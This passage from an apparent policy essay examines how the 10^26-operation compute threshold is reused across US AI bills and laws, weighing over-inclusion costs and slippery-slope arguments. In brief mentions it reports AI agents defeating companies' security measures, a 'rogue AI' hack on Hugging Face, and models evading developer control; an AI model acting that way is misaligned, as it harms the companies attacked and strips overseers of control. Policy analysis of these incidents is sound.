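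Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 about three months after the order. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a covered model by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which is the order's phrase word for word. The bill also copies the order's description of a large computing cluster, including the network speed of 100 gigabits per second. It leaves out the order's lower compute threshold for biological models, although biological weapons are in the first item on the bill's list of critical harms.

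SB 1047's duties were much heavier than the order's. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and adopt a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before using or releasing the model, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would have signed a yearly statement to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in its analysis that the bill created no licensing regime and banned no model merely for exceeding a compute threshold.

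SB 1047 also had a safeguard against over-inclusion that no enacted state law has kept. To be covered, a model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $10 million, the effective threshold would rise to 10^27 without a new vote. At that price, the cost test would have excluded nearly all of the 19 models that Kumar and Manning forecast to be well behind the frontier in 2028.

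From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figure, while the cost floor would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. If the agency had done nothing, 10^26 would have continued to apply. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had the same default, so the provisional figure could have remained in force under either bill.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because, he said, it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the veto message, which called for mandatory safety protocols. In thezvi's view, the bill mainly required companies that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow protocols of their own choosing. SB 53 now requires nearly the same of large developers.

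In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau proposed requiring quarterly reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2025 the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which required a licence to export the weights of such models to most of the world. A company could still train and sell a model at home without a licence.

The framework exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), so the line would have risen as open models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. The agency that wrote the rule had chosen the same figure for a much heavier duty, but it had also added a correction for over-inclusion.

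### How SB 53 gained and lost an audit

Early versions of SB 53 identified large developers by compute alone. In July 2025 a committee attached a heavier duty to the compute line and, in the same package of amendments, narrowed the group of companies subject to it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), one amendment required large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The other added the $100 million revenue screen to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups.

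Two months later, the legislature had dropped the audits and raised the screen to $500 million. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed another concession to opponents. The bill now excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, which gave the threshold a second function.

In the July draft, the 10^26 threshold determined only which companies the law would cover. A company that had trained one model above it would have had to publish a transparency report on every foundation model it released, regardless of size. It could have left a model out of its safety protocol by explaining why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. This was a sensible way to handle over-inclusion, because the company would have had to give a public reason for leaving out an ageing or minor model.

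Under the enacted law, the compute threshold also determines which models need a report. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26, the July draft would have required transparency reports on all its 2026 Claude models, including those that Anthropic says used less compute. The enacted version requires reports only on models above the threshold. The amendment reduced paperwork, but it made the consequences of a badly placed threshold worse, because a model just below it now needs no report even when its developer is covered.

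### Audits, federal testing and a ballot proposal

Illinois tied the 10^26 compute threshold to an audit requirement that California had removed. Its governor signed SB 315 nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have.

Audits add to a needlessly covered company's costs, but far less than a licence might. Suppose an audit costs $400,000 a year, roughly what The Future Society estimated for outside testing of one 10^26 model. Suppose also that a large developer whose only covered model is out of date already spends $350,000 a year on its framework and reports. For 30 such companies, audits would roughly double the yearly cost of over-inclusion, from $10.5 million to $22.5 million, whereas the $10 million licence in the earlier example multiplied it by a hundred.

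Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, the same month Newsom signed SB 53. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. The bill repeats the 2023 order's wording and has no revenue screen, which makes it the clearest case of legislators taking a compute threshold used for reporting and making it, alone, the trigger for a condition on release.

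*California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a ballot measure proposed by a California resident, would use the 10^26 compute threshold in three places. Training above 10^26 would be one of six measures of a company's scale, and a company would have to meet two of them. It would also be one of three ways for a system to count as frontier, alongside passing professional exams in three fields, such as law and medicine, or working on its own for more than 48 hours. Training or deploying a system above 10^26, or 50% above the company's previous most capable system if that was lower, would count as an expansion that could require notice or approval.

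The last test could apply well below 10^26 operations. For example, a company whose largest model had used 4 × 10^25 would reach the trigger at 6 × 10^25. Most of these numbers were meant to be temporary. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the effects of ballot measures, a new independent commission would define the capability threshold. The 10^26 test for frontier systems would apply for at most 150 days after the commission began work. The 2023 order also used its number as a stopgap while officials designed something better.

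### What California recommended in November 2026

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

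The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These are all heavier duties or powers in the sense used for SB 1047, and testing during training starts earlier than most reporting duties.

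*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) lists further proposals. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, because auditors hired by companies depend on keeping their clients happy. Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they could shut a model down. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which differs from the training compute that SB 53 counts.

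Neither the governor's summary nor Johnson's list mentions 10^26 or any other compute figure, so they don't settle whether California would keep the line, lower it or drop it. Their wording suggests the answer differs by duty. The governor's summary describes baseline standards for "all AI developers", which, taken literally, would drop the line for those standards. The shutdown demonstration is for developers of "large" systems, which implies some kind of size test. But a press summary is weak evidence of how a statute will define its terms, and "all AI developers" may just mean the frontier companies that SB 53 already covers.

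The cost of independent testing would depend heavily on which models the law covers. Suppose testing costs $1 million per model. Testing the 19 models above 10^26 that the law would cover needlessly in 2028 would cost $19 million. With a line at 10^25, the law would cover 48 new models, and needless testing would cost about $33 million. If 1,000 developers each had to test a single model, the total would be $1 billion, nearly all of it spent on models that nobody thinks could cause a catastrophe. A state that sets standards for every developer would therefore have to make most of those standards very light or bring back a threshold.

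Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the Department of Technology must send its first advice on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The legislature will therefore be considering the compute threshold and the heavier duties at about the same time, which is probably its best chance to match one to the other.

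The Hugging Face attack was a major cause of this. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, which defined a reportable incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack would have had a good chance of meeting that definition if the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them, and developers would have had 72 hours to report it.

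### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants both a lower compute line and heavier duties. It says it has proposed since June 2026 to cover large developers' models starting at 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

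Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington would decide. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

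The harm figures in Anthropic's draft match those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In California, these figures help determine what companies must write about and report, but in the draft they would limit when the government could stop a model. So drafters reuse other parts of reporting laws for heavier rules, not only compute thresholds. A definition narrow enough to spare companies needless paperwork may be too narrow for deciding when to block a dangerous product.

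Safety advocates objected to this. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Gold (2026) reported the backlash for Semafor in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Anthropic has said that it will revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

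David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later added that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. He also argues that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

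Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for the next few years. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 operations worldwide by the end of 2028, with some companies releasing several each. But Sacks wrote "eventually", and a fixed line gets easier to cross as compute prices fall. A run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at mid-2024 prices. If the price fell sevenfold, the run would cost about $1 million, which many start-ups could afford.

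The draft's treatment of company size therefore matters more than the difference between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic says its proposal is for large developers, while Sacks treats the compute line as enough to bring in start-ups. If the final bill has a revenue screen like California's, a start-up that trains a $1 million model has little to fear from it. Without such a screen, Sacks is right that the line will reach start-ups, even if he overstates how soon.

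His figure for leading models is also doubtful, given Anthropic's account of its own training compute. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover the Claude models that fall below 10^26.

By the earlier reasoning, heavier duties call for a higher threshold, but Anthropic's draft does the opposite. This is more defensible than it looks, because compute would determine only which models evaluators examine, and a judge could block a model only after a finding of imminent danger. That is close to the two-stage filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. The developer of a needlessly covered model would have to have it evaluated, but could probably keep selling it.

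### Does the record show a slippery slope?

People who object to reusing a threshold are making a slippery-slope argument. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh says a slope exists when one decision, which a person may like for its own sake, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision which that person opposes. He describes several ways the first decision can raise the chance of the second.

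In the simplest case, the first step makes the second easier. His example is gun registration, which gives the police a list of owners and so makes it easier to confiscate guns later. AI reporting laws similarly make companies count their compute and write down their safety procedures, and they require the state to have a way to receive the filings. Illinois' auditors will check whether a company follows its published framework, which would hardly be possible without the reporting duty. California went further in September 2026, passing laws to certify independent verification organisations and register AI auditors. A legislature that wants mandatory testing will already have much of the administrative system it needs.

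A second mechanism involves voters whose preferences don't follow the order from light rules to strict ones. Suppose 100 legislators are choosing between no law, a reporting law and a law that adds audits.

| Legislators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Audits | Reports | No law |
| 20 | Reports | No law | Audits |
| 25 | No law | Reports | Audits |
| 20 | No law | Audits | Reports |

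Audits would lose to no law by 65 votes to 35, while reports would beat no law by 55 to 45. But once reports are the law, audits would beat reports by 55 to 45, because the last group of 20 would rather have checked reports than unchecked ones. Someone in that group might be close to a company that already pays for outside evaluation and resents rivals that publish flattering reports without it. The 20 legislators who wanted only reports would end up with audits, their last choice, which could not have passed without their votes for the reporting law.

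Volokh also points out that people often take an existing law as evidence of what is reasonable. The more statutes use 10^26, the more it looks like an expert definition of the frontier, though it began as a placeholder. California's SB 53 includes a version of this tendency by requiring the Department of Technology to consider similar thresholds used elsewhere. If Congress adopted California's number, California would have another reason to keep it.

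The first rules can also strengthen groups that want further ones. California's November recommendations include paying for CalCompute, a planned public computing facility, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. Auditors would gain from every company the law covers, and so would the universities and start-ups using the facility. They would have the same sort of interest in over-inclusion as the police have in cash reports, and raising the compute line would cost them money.

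The opposing argument is that a reporting law can't impose an audit by itself. Each heavier duty needs a new vote, or at least a new rule, and its drafters can change the compute threshold or add another condition. The record gives this some support. Six texts in the table above attach a heavier duty to 10^26, and five of them add another limit, such as a cost floor, a revenue minimum or an exemption for models behind the best open one. Legislatures have also moved towards lighter rules, as in California's SB 53 and New York's June 2025 draft.

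However, the limits that survived are the weaker ones. SB 1047's cost floor and the Diffusion Framework's exemption would have adjusted as technology changed, but neither took effect. The revenue screens in the enacted laws protect small companies but exempt few models, at most four of the 19 needlessly covered in the earlier example for 2028. No legislature or agency that attached a heavier duty to the 10^26 threshold raised that number when it did so.

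The order of events also complicates the slippery-slope argument. SB 1047 contained the heavier duties two years before California had a reporting law in force, and New York's legislators passed their stricter bill before the amended one. Any legislator can easily copy the compute line from a revoked executive order. No state has yet amended a reporting law in force to add a heavier duty at the same line. Illinois enacted its audit and reporting duties together, although it borrowed the reporting template from California.

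Some heavier rules would probably come even without the reporting laws, because the incidents of 2026 gave legislators a reason to act. The expected cost of heavier rules therefore counts against a reporting law only to the extent that the law makes those rules more likely. If the chance of a licence requirement at 10^26 is 20% with a reporting law and 15% without one, the law adds five percentage points. In the worked example of 65 needlessly covered models and $10 million licences, that is $32.5 million in expected cost. Attributing the whole 20% to the reporting law would give $130 million.

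Even the smaller figure is well above the cost of the reports, so the reuse objection can matter without a large effect if the later duty is as expensive as a licence. If the later duty is a $400,000 audit, the increase would have to be 25 points before the audits cost more than the reports.

Drafters copy 10^26 into heavier rules and haven't raised it, so on balance the record supports the objection about the number. It only partly supports the objection's prediction about costs, because the one heavier duty that a state has enacted, Illinois' audit, is much closer in cost to a report than to a licence and applies only to companies with large revenues. California's proposals for testing and shutdown powers could change this within a year.

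A shutdown power costs most companies little unless officials use it. A developer with a dated model would pay to build and demonstrate a way to turn it off, which is easy if the model runs only on the developer's own computers. The large cost comes from a mistaken shutdown order. If a shutdown would cost $50 million and the yearly chance of a mistaken one is 0.1%, the expected cost is $50,000 a year, about the same as the cost assumed earlier for one more transparency report. Independent testing, by contrast, would add a cost for every needlessly covered model.

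Supporters of disclosure rules have reasons not to promise that the rules will stay light. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policies, and Bailey's AEI report calls transparency a starting point. If the reports show that companies manage risk badly, legislators are meant to act on them. People who think heavier duties are justified will see that as a benefit. The remaining objection is to applying those duties at the same compute line, because evidence that the best models are dangerous does little to show whether a model well behind them needs an audit.

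### Whether a clause could keep the line for reporting

A legislature could specify that its compute threshold may trigger only reporting duties. But in the United States, an ordinary statute generally can't limit what a later legislature may pass. The later legislature could repeal the clause or enact a conflicting audit duty with the same majority it needs for any other bill.

Such a clause would do more to restrain agencies. If New York's new office wrote a rule that used 10^26 for a purpose the statute forbids, a court could strike the rule down. This would address the problem Kini described in banking. A legislator who wanted to add a heavier duty would also have to publicly propose deleting the clause, and opponents could use that in the debate.

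California has a stronger safeguard. Its constitution lets voters pass statutes directly, and the legislature can't amend or repeal those statutes without another public vote unless the measure allows it. A ballot measure that restricted the 10^26 threshold to reporting duties would therefore bind the legislature, though not future voters. New York and Illinois don't let voters pass ordinary statutes this way. Congress could also limit the states to reporting rules, but it could still impose federal licences.

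Volokh argues that a firm barrier of this kind can make a modest law easier to pass. If a constitution ruled out confiscating guns, some owners who now oppose registration might accept it. Similarly, a guarantee against licensing might persuade companies that oppose reporting, because it could lead to licensing, to accept it. But a voter-approved guarantee would be as hard to correct as the threshold it protected. If it fixed the threshold as well as the reporting duty, the legislature could not raise the threshold when hundreds of outdated models had crossed it, or lower it when a dangerous model needed only 3 × 10^25 operations.

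An expiry date would be more flexible. The legislature could let the 10^26 threshold lapse after three years unless it voted to renew it, which would force a decision on the number without ruling out any duty. SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 both had a date on which an agency was supposed to replace the figure, but their fallback clauses removed the pressure to act. With a real expiry, though, the reporting duty would lapse along with the threshold if the legislature failed to agree in time.
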